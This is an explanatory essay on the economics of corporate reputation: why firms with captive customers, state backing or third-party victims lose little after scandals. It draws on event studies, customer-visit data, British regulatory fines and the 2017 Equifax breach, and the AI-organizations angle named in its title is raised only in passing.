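# Why dominant and too-big-to-fail firms survive scandals, and what this implies for AI-run organizations

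## How reputation is meant to restrain a firm

In economics, a firm's reputation is how other people expect it to behave, judged mostly by its record. A good reputation is worth money because customers pay more for a product they trust, lenders charge less interest, and capable people want to work there. A firm that cheats risks losing these advantages on top of any fine, and economists have long treated that risk as a restraint on firms even without a court or a regulator.

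Reputation seems to fail as a restraint in some well-known cases. Reporters, courts or legislators establish that a large firm deceived people or put them in danger, the chief executive apologises, and a year later most of the firm's customers have stayed. Boeing, Facebook, Wells Fargo and the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric have each gone through some version of this since 2010. All of them lost something, and a few lost a great deal, but fewer customers left than one would expect from the theory. Explaining why requires a fairly exact account of how reputation is supposed to restrain a firm, since the process depends on a chain of events that can stop at several points. The same account is relevant to today's AI companies, and to organizations that may one day leave most of their decisions to AI systems, with little human direction.

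### From misconduct to lost profit

The chain starts when a firm does something that cuts its costs immediately without anyone outside knowing. For example, a manufacturer skips a safety test, or a food company switches to a cheaper ingredient without changing the label.

Someone must then discover the misconduct, which may not happen. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined all the reported fraud cases in large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to see who had exposed them. Investors, auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American securities markets, exposed fewer than one might expect. Employees, journalists and the regulators of particular industries exposed many, and people were more likely to come forward if they had access to inside information or stood to earn a reward.

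*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023), a later paper by the same economists, Dyck, Morse and Zingales, concludes that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. The estimate uses the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which brought extra scrutiny to its former clients and made frauds already under way there more likely to come out. Comparing those clients with other companies shows roughly how much fraud normally stays hidden. The paper treats its estimate of the hidden share as a lower bound, so the true rate of detection may be even lower.

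Outsiders must also connect the misconduct with the firm. Klein and Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), on which most later theory builds, assumes that buyers know who made what they bought. When buyers cannot tell, the whole industry loses some sales over a bad product, and the firm that made it bears only its share of the loss.

Jonathan Karpoff, a financial economist who has measured reputational losses with several co-authors, traces a firm's loss to the terms on which others will deal with it. Bad headlines reduce a firm's profit only when customers buy less or want a discount, lenders raise the interest rate, suppliers ask for cash in advance, or staff leave or have to be paid more to stay. These people are the firm's *counterparties*, meaning those who deal with it by choice, and the profit it loses through their reactions is its *reputational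 penalty*. That penalty does not include fines and damages, or the harm to a *third party*, someone whom the firm can injure but who has no dealings with it and so no business to take away.

Iacobucci (2014), in *On the Interaction between Legal and Reputational Sanctions*, distinguishes two motives counterparties might have for reacting to misconduct. One is the wish to punish, as in a boycott. Punishing the firm leaves the punisher worse off, so in a market with many buyers each has a reason to let the others do it. The other motive is self-interest, because people have learned something about the firm from its misconduct and now expect to do worse by dealing with it. Iacobucci thinks self-interest is much more plausible in large markets because it needs no coordination. But a customer who believes the misconduct has no bearing on what she buys has no self-interested reason to leave, however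 much she disapproves.

What people learn from a firm's offence also depends on how other firms behave. In Iacobucci's model, obeying the law costs some firms little and others a lot. The reputational penalty is largest when only the high-cost firms offend, because customers can then tell from an offence which type a firm is. If every firm in the trade commits the same offence, customers cannot use it to tell the two types apart, and the penalty shrinks.

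It is still unclear which counterparties react most in practice, and what they react to. *Hacking corporate reputations* (Akey, Lewellen and colleagues, 2026) uses data breaches to study this question and how firms repair the damage, and notes that little research exists on firms' responses.

In the last step, managers who foresee the departures and the worse terms decide that the gain from misconduct is not worth it, and so they refrain. This does not require good character. Klein and Leffler explicitly assume that managers want wealth and attach no value to honesty for its own sake.

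### When misconduct pays

A single inequality captures the decision. Misconduct pays when

G > p(sV + F)

Here G is the gain, p the chance of exposure, V the present value of the firm's future profit, s the share of that profit the firm would lose as counterparties leave or demand better terms, and F the fine. Present value gives less weight to profits further in the future. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a profit of 50 a year for ever is worth 1,000 today.

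Klein and Leffler consider the extreme case in which exposure is certain, every customer leaves, and no law imposes a fine (p = 1, s = 1, F = 0). The condition then reduces to G > V. Even customers this well informed and unforgiving are not enough on their own to keep a firm honest. Under textbook perfect competition, the price just covers the cost of production, so future profit V is zero and the firm loses nothing when its customers leave. Honest quality needs a price somewhat above cost, so that the firm has future profit to lose if it cheats. Klein and Leffler point out that Adam Smith had seen something of this in 1776, when he explained the high wages of goldsmiths by the precious metals in their care.

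Real cases are much less extreme. As an illustration, suppose two firms each have future profit worth 1,000, a 0.3 chance of exposure and a fine of 20. The first has close rivals and would lose 25 per cent of its future profit in a scandal, while the second, whose customers are more or less captive, would lose 2 per cent.

| Illustrative firm | V | s | F | Expected loss, p(sV + F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
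| Customers can leave | 1,000 | 0.25 | 20 | 81 |
| Captive customers | 1,000 | 0.02 | 20 | 12 |
| Captive customers, larger fine | 1,000 | 0.02 | 250 | 81 |
| Captive customers, twice the profit | 2,000 | 0.02 | 20 | 18 |

Suppose each firm can make 50 by cheating. The first would give up an expected 81, so it has good reason not to cheat. The second risks only 12, so it cheats. Their managers may have the same character, and the law treats both firms the same.

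A government could make up the difference with much larger fines. A fine of about 147 would remove this particular temptation, but the fine would have to rise from 20 to 250 to give the second firm the same expected loss as the first, 81. The state would then be supplying all of the deterrence, whereas the first firm's customers supplied most of it at no cost to the state.

The inequality simplifies by using one probability for both kinds of loss, but customers may know what a firm did long before anyone can prove it in court. Iacobucci's model assumes that everyone can see the conduct and only the fine is uncertain. On that assumption, the first firm's expected loss rises to 256, while the second firm's rises to only 26. Better information therefore adds little to a firm's expected loss unless customers can act on it.

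The inequality also treats the fine and the reputational loss as independent, and Iacobucci's main argument is that they are not. Breaking the law despite a heavy fine is a worse sign about a firm than breaking it when the fine is trivial. But a heavy fine also deters many unsound firms from breaking the law, which makes a clean record weaker evidence of soundness. The reputational loss comes from the gap between how offenders and firms with clean records are judged, so a larger fine can increase or reduce it. The figure of 250 is therefore right only if s stays the same.

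### Why a dominant firm may have more to lose

*Market power*, the ability to raise prices or lower quality without losing many customers, has two opposing effects on how a firm behaves. It lowers s, which is why the example so far suggests that a firm with market power will behave worse. But it also tends to raise V, and by Klein and Leffler's reasoning a firm with more future profit to lose has more reason to be careful. A monopolist may therefore have more reason to behave well than a firm that barely covers its costs and has little future profit to give up for a quick gain.

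Several economists have made versions of this argument. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tested it on American banks: more competition, on his hypothesis, reduced the value of a bank's charter (in effect, its right to go on earning a banker's profits), and banks with less to lose then took bigger risks. Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, worked out how competition can do this in an ordinary product market. She begins with the lowest price that keeps a firm honest, which in the simplest case is

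price = c + ((1 − δ)/δ) × saving

where c is the unit cost of the good product, the saving is what the firm would pocket on each unit by making a bad one, and δ is the weight it gives to next period's profit relative to this period's. With δ at 0.95 and a saving of 10, the firm needs a margin of about 0.53 on each sale. That is a modest sum, yet competition can remove it. A firm can cut its price for one period without becoming any less trustworthy, since what it saves by cheating today does not depend on today's price, and its reason for staying honest lies in the prices it expects to charge later. If a price cut wins customers who then stay, every firm has a reason to try it, and the margin that kept them all honest disappears.

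The last row of the table doubles the captive-customer firm's future profit to 2,000 and leaves s at 0.02. Its expected loss rises from 12 to 18, still far below the gain of 50. To match the first firm's expected loss of 81, it would need a V of 12,500 with s unchanged, or an s of 0.125, half the first firm's, with V at 2,000. The higher-profits argument is therefore correct but incomplete. A dominant firm that customers can still leave in fair numbers may well be more careful than a less profitable firm, but the loss depends on the product of s and V, which can be small even when V is large if s is close to zero. The gain from cheating may also grow, since a firm that doubled its profit by doubling its customers has twice as many customers to cheat.

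Klein and Leffler's model and Kranton's, which both favour the profitable firm, make the generous assumption that a firm that cheats loses all its customers. That sets s at 1, so only V can vary. *Imperfect competition and commitment* (Bar-Isaac, 2004) relaxes this assumption. A disgraced firm in its model may go on selling at a lower price, so the penalty is the difference between what the business is worth with a good name and what it is worth with a bad one. Rivals reduce both values, so adding more of them can widen or narrow the difference. When there are few rivals, a bad name may still be quite profitable, and another competitor can make the firm more trustworthy because a disgraced firm would then lose market share as well as having to lower its price. When there are very many, even a good name earns next to nothing, and the promise of quality collapses, as in Kranton's account.

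*Reputation and Competition* (Hörner, 2002) adapts an argument by the economist Bengt Holmström to give another reason to doubt that a monopolist will stay careful. If a monopolist always tried hard, years of good results would convince its customers of its quality, and they would put an occasional bad result down to luck. Because a bad result would hardly change what they were willing to pay, the firm could stop trying, so its good behaviour would not last. Competition changes this because customers compare the firm with its rivals, and one bad experience can be enough to convince a customer that a rival is better. However, Hörner assumes that customers can switch at no cost, and much of the trouble with real firms starts because their customers can't.

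### Where the chain can break

Hörner relates his result to the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 distinction between *exit* and *voice*. Exit means leaving a firm whose conduct or quality has worsened, while voice means trying to change the firm instead of leaving, through complaint, protest, lawsuit or politics. The reputational penalty works through exit, or through a threat of exit credible enough to win better terms.

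Several things can keep customers and lenders from leaving a firm. A *switching cost* is whatever a customer must spend or give up to change supplier, such as retraining staff or moving years of records. A *network effect* exists when a product is worth more to each user the more others use it, as with a telephone system, so a person who leaves alone loses the value those other users added. *Lock-in* occurs when such losses outweigh the gain from leaving. An *implicit government guarantee* is a widespread belief, not written into any law, that the state would rescue a firm rather than let it fail. A lender who expects to be repaid either way need not care much how the firm behaves.

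The chain from misconduct to lost profit can accordingly fail in any of these ways:

- Nobody outside learns of the misconduct, or they learn of it and cannot tell which firm was responsible.
- People learn of it and conclude that any other firm would have done the same.
- The victims are third parties, and the customers have no reason to expect worse treatment for themselves.
- There is no other supplier, or the others have no capacity to spare.
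- Other suppliers exist, but switching costs or network effects make moving to them dearer than staying.
- The buyer is addicted to the product, or depends on the firm for something it cannot do without.
- The state will not let the firm fail, so lenders and depositors stay put.
- The firm does lose profit, but the managers who took the decision have collected their bonuses and gone. V belongs to the firm, and a manager who expects to leave in two years may count very little of it.

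## What competition does to the cost of misconduct

Economists can't directly observe s, the fraction of future profit that a firm loses when counterparties react to its misconduct, so they have mostly inferred it from share prices. A share price reflects what investors expect a firm to earn. If investors think customers will leave, the price should fall when the news comes out, well before the lost sales appear in the accounts.

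### Reading the penalty from share prices

The standard tool is an *event study*, which measures how much a share price moved when news came out, beyond the market's own movement. The economist estimates how closely the share followed the market over an ordinary period, often about a year of trading, and uses this to predict what it would have returned in the days around the news had there been no news. The *abnormal return* is the actual return minus the predicted one.

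Suppose a company worth $10 billion loses 8 per cent of its value in the days around a scandal. If its share price normally moves in step with the market, and the market falls by 2 per cent over the same days, the abnormal return is −6 per cent, a loss of $600 million. If fines, settlements and legal fees come to $150 million, the other $450 million is the method's estimate of the reputational loss.

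Results of this kind are the main evidence that reputational penalties are large. *Do product market threats discipline corporate misconduct?*, by Chen, Su and colleagues, cites a 2012 survey in which Karpoff reviewed more than fifty studies, and reports that the exposed firms lost far more value than they paid in legal costs. But the $450 million is a residual, so it includes any other loss the economist forgets to subtract. Investors may have expected a larger fine than the firm eventually paid. Some of the firm's past profit may have come from the misconduct itself, and that profit ends with the misconduct whatever customers think. If the firm published false accounts, part of the fall in its share price only removes the inflation those accounts caused. A scandal can also lower the firm's value by making bankruptcy more likely. These errors all make reputation look more important than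 it is, although a leak can have the opposite effect, because the price may have fallen before the measurement starts.

Securities class actions, in which shareholders jointly sue a company for misleading them, tend to follow shareholder losses, so a sample of these suits is partly a sample of firms whose shares have just fallen. In *Competition and the Reputational Costs of Litigation*, von Meyerinck, Pursiainen and Schmid examined 3,074 such suits filed since 1996 and found an average abnormal return of −9.8 per cent from ten trading days before the filing to one day after. The median was −3.9 per cent, and in at least a quarter of the cases the shares did better than predicted, so a minority of very negative returns accounts for much of the average.

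Losses look smaller still in a broader sample. Chen and colleagues measured returns over 30 days around about 22,500 announcements of penalties for breaking federal rules. The average loss was between 0.3 and 0.9 per cent, depending on how much competition the firm faced. Many of these offences were minor. The most common type, workplace safety violations, cost firms about $32,000 each in penalties. Even so, exposure usually costs a firm much less than the famous scandals suggest.

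### Counting customers at the door

A more direct approach is to count customers. Von Meyerinck and colleagues did this with location data from SafeGraph, a company that tracked about 10 per cent of American mobile phones. They studied 29 securities class actions filed between March 2018 and February 2020 against companies with shops or restaurants, including CVS, Costco, AT&T and Papa John's. They compared these companies' 25,155 outlets in the data with 123,129 outlets of other firms in the same line of business and the same ZIP code, so that a local slump or a poor month for restaurants would affect both groups.

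In the month of the filing and the five months after it, visits to the sued firms' outlets fell by about 4 per cent relative to visits to neighbouring outlets. Less demanding versions of the calculation gave falls of 5 to 7 per cent. In one of them, visits to the neighbouring outlets rose by almost 2 per cent, which suggests that some customers went to a rival. The relative figure therefore somewhat overstates the sued firms' losses, because the outlets used for comparison benefited from the suit.

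Visits fell more where the sued firm faced more local competition. The researchers measured local concentration by squaring each firm's share of the outlets in a ZIP code and adding the squares, which gives 1 for a single firm and 0.1 for ten firms of equal size. When competition was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between outlets in the sample), visits fell by about four percentage points more. Their estimates imply a loss of roughly 7 per cent of visits where ten equal chains compete, and of about 1 per cent where only three do. Where the sued firm had just one competing brand in its ZIP code, the researchers observed no fall. The study could not examine outlets with no competitor, since they had no neighbour to serve as a comparison.

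The rival also had to be a close substitute. Competitors in the sued company's narrow line of business mattered most, and firms that shared only its broad sector made no additional difference. Nearby competition had the strongest effect, but statewide concentration also mattered.

Securities suits are useful here because the alleged victims are shareholders rather than customers. In the Papa John's case, shareholders claimed that the company had failed to disclose sexual harassment and other misconduct by executives. Some customers stayed away, though the alleged misconduct had no obvious effect on the food, so they had little self-interested reason to leave. They may have disapproved, or they may have suspected that a company with badly behaved executives would also cut corners on its food.

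To separate these motives, von Meyerinck and colleagues compared counties. Visits fell more in counties with more religious people, more Republican voters, more associations and charities, and higher voter turnout. They argue that worries about quality would be similar everywhere, so the differences indicate that at least some customers were reacting on moral grounds. This is suggestive, but people in those counties may also be quicker to infer bad products from bad executives. The differences are also small. Visits fell about 0.9 points more where religious membership was one standard deviation higher, and about 1.5 points more where Republican voting was, compared with four points for competition. Whether customers had alternatives seems to have mattered more than how strongly local people were likely to disapprove.

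The study's effective sample is smaller than the number of outlets suggests, because it covers only 29 suits and six chains (AT&T, Sonic, Papa John's, Sprint, CVS and Walgreens) supplied about 70 per cent of the outlets. The crowded markets in the sample are also mostly restaurant markets. Nearly 3,000 Papa John's outlets had more than 53,000 neighbours for comparison, while 2,600 CVS drugstores had about 2,450. Some of the apparent effect of competition may therefore arise because it is easier for customers to skip a pizza than to move a prescription to another pharmacy.

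Company accounts provide evidence from many more cases, about 3,400 suits since 1996. In the quarter of the filing and the three that followed, the sued firms' revenue was 7 to 8 per cent lower relative to other firms in the industry. The loss was about 1.5 percentage points larger for each standard deviation increase in competition. Share returns were also one percentage point worse for each standard deviation increase. Firms with no listed competitor in their industry lost about 5 per cent of their share value, compared with 10 per cent for the rest. However, competition alone explains only about 0.1 per cent of the variation in these returns, so other factors must account for most of the difference in damage between suits.

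The penalty may also be temporary. Visits returned to roughly their earlier level about six months after the filing, but revenue showed no similar recovery. One explanation the researchers offer is that firms cut prices to win customers back, which would have lowered revenue per visit. Having to cut prices would still be a reputational penalty. But the study did not observe prices, and its visit and revenue data come from different samples.

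Firms accused of fraud also lost business with their large corporate customers, according to a 2014 study by Johnson, Xie and Yi that von Meyerinck and colleagues cite. A large customer doesn't face the coordination problem that weakens a consumer boycott, because its departure hurts the supplier even if nobody else leaves, but it still needs another supplier to go to.

### Do firms under threat behave better?

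If exposure harms firms more in a competitive market, firms in such markets should also offend less. Chen and colleagues tested this on 8,427 listed American firms between 2000 and 2018, a total of 64,173 firm-years (one firm observed for one year). They took their misconduct data from Violation Tracker, a database of penalties imposed by federal agencies and the Justice Department.

Their measure of competition uses the product descriptions that American companies must include in their annual reports. It compares the words a firm uses for its own products with the changes in the words its rivals use for theirs. If rivals start describing products like the firm's, the firm gets a higher score for competitive threat. Unlike a measure of industry concentration, this measure gives each firm its own score, which changes every year.

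At least one violation appeared in 17 per cent of observations in the third with the least competitive threat, compared with 7.4 per cent in the third with the most. This raw comparison is misleading because firms with violations were much larger, with average assets of $16 billion against $1.7 billion for the others, and a large firm has more workplaces where something can go wrong. After adjusting for size, profitability, debt, industry and year, an increase of one standard deviation in threat was still associated with penalties about 30 per cent lower. The pattern also appeared with other measures of competition, and when the researchers used federal court records instead of Violation Tracker.

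Violation Tracker lists only offences that the authorities caught and penalised. A firm that inspectors rarely visit will look well behaved, and the adjustment for size can only partly correct for this. Also, some unmeasured feature of an industry might both attract rivals and reduce offences.

Import tariff cuts give a better test, because an individual firm usually has little control over their timing. When the United States cuts a tariff, foreign goods become cheaper and domestic manufacturers face more competition. Chen and colleagues identified 36 cuts that were at least three times the median cut in the same industry, and compared the affected firms with others over the three years before and after each cut. Penalties at the affected firms fell by about 19 per cent relative to the others, and the difference became statistically clear in the second year. When the researchers assigned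 imaginary tariff cuts to industries at random, they found no such fall.

The tariff result gives only limited support to the idea that competition restrains firms. It only just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance. Penalties at the affected firms were also somewhat lower in the two years before the cuts, though those estimates are too imprecise to rule out chance. Chen and colleagues don't claim that the tariff cuts were random, and they describe their findings as associations consistent with the view that competition disciplines firms.

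They then split the firms at the median level of threat and looked at what happened to offenders in each group. All figures are in percentage points.

| Outcome linked to a violation | Below-median threat | Further difference above the median |
|---|---|---|
| Sales growth | −1.4 | −16.6 |
| Growth in sales per employee | +0.7 | −10.1 |
| Return that shareholders require | +0.6 | +2.4 |

The result is in the direction the theory predicts, but the sales figure is too large to attribute to customers leaving. Firms under more threat that had no violation grew about 18 points faster than other firms, which suggests that many were young and expanding quickly. The offenders were mostly large and established. Even after the adjustment for size, the comparison therefore probably mixes the cost of misconduct with the ordinary difference between growing and mature companies.

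The estimated effects on share prices are more plausible in size. Shares in the third of firms most threatened by competitors fell by an average of 0.9 per cent over 30 days when a violation became public, compared with 0.3 per cent for the least threatened third. The most threatened firms lost 1.5 per cent after offences against customers and 1.2 per cent after offences against employees. Environmental offences produced no statistically clear fall at any level of competition. Staff turnover also rose more after violations at firms under greater threat, but that estimate was only marginally significant.

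Firms facing more threat from competitors also seem to take more precautions. They had fewer workplace injuries, were more likely to hire one of the four largest accounting firms as auditor, and more often tied executives' pay to social or environmental targets. An agency that rates companies' social conduct gave them fewer bad marks but no more good ones. This fits an effort to avoid costly scandals better than an effort to attract customers by doing good.

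Chen and colleagues exclude utilities and financial firms, including banks, from their sample, and von Meyerinck and colleagues also exclude financial firms. Researchers often do this because regulation makes these industries hard to compare with others. But the excluded industries include some where one would expect customers and lenders to discipline firms least, because a household often has only one electricity supplier and the state may back a large bank. The studies compare more competition with less among ordinary companies, and provide no direct evidence about firms that are sole suppliers or have state backing.

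### When competition encourages misconduct

The economist Andrei Shleifer argued in 2004 that competition can instead encourage misconduct. Where the rule of law is weak, a firm whose rivals bribe officials may have to do the same to win contracts. Shleifer also suggested that ethical behaviour may be like a good that people buy more of as they get richer, in which case owners with thin profits will behave less ethically. Managers under competitive pressure may also focus on the next financial results and neglect safety or compliance.

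Misconduct can be widespread in crowded markets. Thanassoulis (2023), in *Competition and Misconduct*, points to payment protection insurance in Britain, which was meant to cover loan repayments if the borrower could not make them. The market had 6,619 active firms in 2008, yet mis-selling was so common that it eventually cost the industry tens of billions of pounds. He also cites studies linking more competition to fake online reviews and to tax avoidance by Chinese companies. But misconduct also occurs where there are few competitors. Between 7 and 18 banks set Libor, an interest rate used in contracts around the world, and some manipulated it.

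His explanation starts from the order of events. Firms set their prices, customers choose a firm, and only then does each firm decide in private how far to cheat. Some customers suspect nothing. For each customer, the firm earns an honest margin m (price minus cost) and can add y by cheating. The chance of conviction is φy, so it rises with the amount of cheating, and a convicted firm loses a share δ of its profit. The owner also has some conscience. Each dollar gained does α dollars of harm, and ω is the weight she gives to it. Her payoff per customer is

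(m + y)(1 − δφy) − ωαy

and the amount of cheating that maximises it is

y = (1 − ωα − δφm) / (2δφ)

or zero if this is negative. The margin m has a minus sign, so a firm that earns more from honest business cheats less. For instance, let ωα be 0.3 and δφ be 0.05. With a margin of 10 the firm takes an extra 2 from each customer, and with a margin of 4 it takes 5. At a margin of 14 it stops cheating altogether. The logic is Klein and Leffler's, except that the firm loses part of its honest profit to a legal penalty instead of to departing customers. The number of customers drops out of the formula, because losing half of them would halve the gain, the harm and the expected penalty together.

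A new competitor's effect on misconduct therefore depends on its effect on margins. In what Thanassoulis calls a mass market, products are much alike and firms respond to a newcomer by cutting prices, so margins shrink and cheating increases. In a niche market, a firm may instead raise its price and concentrate on the customers who value its product most, so its margin grows and cheating declines. Such pricing is one possible explanation for why credit card rates stayed well above banks' costs even with hundreds of issuers.

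The result changes again if people find a type of misconduct repugnant in itself. Thanassoulis suggests money laundering as an example, and assumes the discomfort is the same however much of it a person does. A small firm in a crowded market would gain too little to outweigh that discomfort, so such a market stays clean. In mass markets, this kind of misconduct is most likely with an intermediate number of firms, and he notes that studies of industrial pollution and of manipulated earnings have found roughly that pattern. He says it is an open question which offences bankers find repugnant.

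These arguments are compatible with the evidence from shops and share prices. This is because competition can raise s, which von Meyerinck and colleagues in effect measure, while reducing the honest profit that matters in Thanassoulis's model. Competition can also make exposure more likely, since, as Chen and colleagues note, firms in highly competitive markets are more inclined to publicise their rivals' wrongdoing. But it can make cheating more tempting when a contract won by bribery would keep a struggling firm in business.

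Competition is most likely to restrain a firm when customers learn of misconduct reasonably soon, can switch to a close substitute, and pay enough that the firm wants to keep them. The first condition was not met when borrowers were mis-sold insurance. They had thousands of sellers to choose from, but this did little to protect them while they did not know they were being cheated.

For competition to deter misconduct, customers must also want the misconduct to stop. Thanassoulis cites a study of American vehicle testing that found garages facing more competition were more likely to relax the required standards. A driver with an old car wants it to pass and can take it to another garage if it fails. The people who breathe the exhaust are not the garage's customers, so strict garages lose business to lenient ones.

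## When the people harmed are not the customers

The people who breathe a badly tested car's exhaust are not customers of the garage that passed it, so they can't punish it by taking their business elsewhere. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Lott, Karpoff and Rankine, 1999) gives a similar example. If an electroplating company dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer, fishermen downstream suffer, but the company's customers still get equally good plated metal. In such cases, s is close to zero in the inequality G > p(sV + F), so misconduct pays whenever G > pF. If the gain G is 50 and the chance of exposure p is 0.3, only a fine F above about 167 will deter the company.

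Harm to outsiders can still affect a firm's business indirectly. A customer who learns that a firm falsified its discharge records may doubt its quality tests, and a town may resist a new incinerator if the operator has a bad record elsewhere. Estimating how much money these reactions cost a firm requires evidence as well as theory.

### A cleaner test in Britain

American scandals usually come out in stages, from rumour and investigation to charges, settlement and private lawsuits, and the share price moves at each one. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) avoided this problem by studying Britain between 2001 and 2011. The Financial Services Authority, then the country's financial regulator, normally kept an investigation secret until it had established misconduct and set the penalty. It then published the offence, the fine and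 any compensation in a single announcement. Shareholder lawsuits were almost unknown in Britain, so investors had little reason to expect further legal costs.

The researchers started with 341 announcements by the regulator and the London Stock Exchange, of which 83 concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. They dropped 28 cases in which the news had come out early, and another 15 in which the compensation was unspecified, the company had changed owners or other news coincided with the announcement. In 26 of the remaining 40 cases, the firm had wronged its customers or investors, for example by selling unsuitable mortgage products or delaying important news. In the other 14, the victims were third parties.

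The table gives the average abnormal return over three days and what remains of it after subtracting the payments. All figures are percentages of the firm's market value.

| Who was harmed | Abnormal return | Fine | Compensation | Estimated reputational effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers or investors (26 cases) | −2.62 | 0.13 | 0.18 | −2.31 |
| Third parties (14 cases) | +0.24 | 0.19 | 0.00 | +0.43 |
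| All 40 cases | −1.68 | 0.15 | 0.12 | −1.41 |

Across all the cases, the reputational loss was about nine times the average fine, or about five times the fine and compensation together. Firms that harmed third parties paid larger fines relative to their value, but the estimated effect on their reputation was slightly positive and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Armour and colleagues suggest that some investors may have been relieved that the firm had not cheated its own customers.

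They also found no difference in losses between offences that clearly raised profit, such as mis-selling, and lapses such as poor protection of client data. If the loss were simply the profit that ended with the misconduct, the profitable offences should have cost firms more.

However, 14 cases is a small sample, and the margin of error is wide enough to include a loss of about 2 per cent. The difference between the two groups is statistically significant, but it shrinks from 2.8 percentage points to 1.5 after adjusting for the firm's size, its industry, the size of the payments and whether the announcement came after the financial crisis began. Half of the third-party cases were failures to report transactions properly, and HSBC and UBS each paid only £100,000 for theirs. Investors may have ignored these offences because they seemed technical, rather than because the victims were outsiders.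 A better test would use offences that obviously harmed outsiders.

### Pollution costs about as much as the law makes it cost

Pollution provides such a test. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, compared the fall in polluters' share prices with their fines, damages and clean-up costs. The firms' losses in market value were about equal to their legal penalties, and firms with larger penalties lost more. The researchers concluded that the law is the main discipline on polluters.

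Mirova's *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, an asset manager's summary of the paper, describes a sample of 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, in which the first report of an allegation lowered the share price by an average of 1.69 per cent. In the 148 cases with data on penalties, legal costs averaged 2.26 per cent of the firm's value, while the share price fell by 0.62 per cent. Without the cases that first reached the press at settlement, reputation accounted for about a fifth of the loss, and that share could have been due to chance. Earlier work by Karpoff and Lott on firms that defrauded the people they dealt with had attributed more than 90 per cent of the loss to reputation.

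The cases were serious enough to make this contrast informative. The earlier version of the study covered 283 violations up to 1991, including the rupture of a Kerr-McGee storage tank that spread radioactive gas over part of eastern Oklahoma. Lott and colleagues found their cases through the index of the *Wall Street Journal*, so investors and many customers could have read about them. If publicity alone were enough to cause a reputational loss, this sample should have shown one. However, the mean fine or damage award was $9.43 million and the median only $600,000, so a few large cases account for most of the money.

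The result also seems to have lasted. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the 2005 analysis and confirmed it, then applied the method to more recent violations. Share prices fell less than before, and there was still no clear reputational penalty on average. Legal penalties had risen in dollars but fallen relative to the value of the firms. Deterrence depends on the size of the fine relative to the gain from polluting, not relative to the value of the firm. But if violations became more profitable as firms grew, legal penalties, the main restraint on them, became weaker.

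If customers won't punish a kind of misconduct, the state has to impose the whole penalty. In *Regulatory sanctions and reputational damage in financial markets*, a short VoxEU account of the British study for a general audience, Armour, Mayer and Polo therefore argue that penalties should be much larger when the victims are third parties. In their British data, fines were only slightly larger in such cases, averaging 0.19 per cent of firm value against 0.13 per cent in other cases.

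### Equifax and the people in its files

Equifax is one of the three main American credit bureaus, along with Experian and TransUnion. A bureau collects records of people's loans, payments and addresses, turns them into reports and credit scores, and sells these to businesses that want to know whether someone is likely to repay. Most American lenders supply the records voluntarily, so someone who takes out a credit card usually gets a file at Equifax without signing up with the company, and can't close it by taking her business elsewhere.

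Equifax's clients in 2017 included banks, mortgage lenders, employers, telephone companies and governments, and none supplied as much as 3 per cent of its revenue, according to its annual report (*Form 10-K*). Equifax also sold credit monitoring to consumers, so some of the people in its files were customers too, but these sales were a small part of its business.

From mid-May to July 2017, criminals used a flaw in the software behind one of Equifax's websites to enter the company's network. Equifax's security staff had discussed the flaw at a meeting in March, but the company did not repair it until August. Expired security certificates delayed its discovery of the intrusion. The thieves obtained names, birth dates, addresses, about 209,000 credit card numbers, and Social Security numbers, which Americans use for tax and credit.

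Equifax announced the breach on 7 September 2017 and said that it affected 143 million people. The number later rose to 148 million, or 56 per cent of American adults, according to *The Equifax Data Breach* (2018), a report by the House Oversight Committee's majority staff. Equifax also contacted about 860,000 people in Britain and identified 19,000 victims in Canada. Its investigators found no evidence that the thieves had reached the main credit-reporting databases, so lenders had little reason to think the reports they bought had become less accurate, even if the company's security appalled them.

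### What investors feared

Equifax's shares fell 39 per cent from peak to trough in the quarter of the announcement, from $147.02 to $89.59. With about 120 million shares, that is a loss of some $6.9 billion. If nearly all of it reflected departing customers, Equifax would be a poor example of a firm that escapes reputational discipline.

But investors did not yet know what the breach would cost in court. The $6.9 billion fall comes to about $47 for each of the 148 million people affected, so the prospect of modest compensation for all of them could have explained the entire fall. Equifax reported that by early 2018 it faced class actions from consumers, shareholders and financial institutions, and investigations by 49 state attorneys general and several federal and foreign agencies. Unlike the British investors in the earlier study, who learned the penalty along with the offence, Equifax's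 investors had to guess what the company would pay, and they probably guessed too high.

In July 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million, and up to $700 million, to settle with the Federal Trade Commission, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and most of the states. Even the larger sum is less than $5 for each person affected. People who could document losses from identity theft or fraud could claim up to $20,000, and those who already had credit monitoring could ask for $125 in cash instead of more monitoring. But the settlement initially set aside only $31 million for these cash payments, enough to pay about 248,000 people in full. So many people applied that, within two weeks of announcing the deal, the Commission warned them to expect far less than $125. In 2023 Britain's financial regulator fined the company's British arm about £11 million.

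The share price had begun to recover long before the settlement. In the last quarter of 2017 it ranged from $105 to $121. An investor who held the shares throughout 2017 and reinvested the dividends gained about 0.6 per cent, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies returned about 21 per cent. Shares held by outside investors were worth $16.5 billion in June 2017, and Equifax put them at $15.1 billion a year later. By June 2019 they had almost regained their old value, at $16.3 billion (Equifax, 2020), although the wider market had risen over those two years.

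### Did the lenders leave?

Equifax's revenue is a better guide than its share price to what customers did. It grew from $2.3 billion in 2013 to $3.14 billion in 2016, partly through acquisitions, and rose another 7 per cent to $3.36 billion in 2017. In 2018, the first full year after the breach, it was about $3.41 billion, up only 1 to 2 per cent. Equifax reported fourth-quarter revenue of $835.3 million that year, slightly lower than a year earlier but 2 per cent higher excluding exchange-rate effects. Customers did not leave en masse, but the company's growth almost stopped for a time.

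Equifax acknowledged that the breach had slowed its growth in 2017 and that some customers had deferred or cancelled new contracts and projects. It did not name them or say whether they had taken the work to Experian or TransUnion, so it is unclear how much business moved to those competitors, if any. Lenders could leave, since many of Equifax's important contracts allowed the customer to end them for any reason with written notice.
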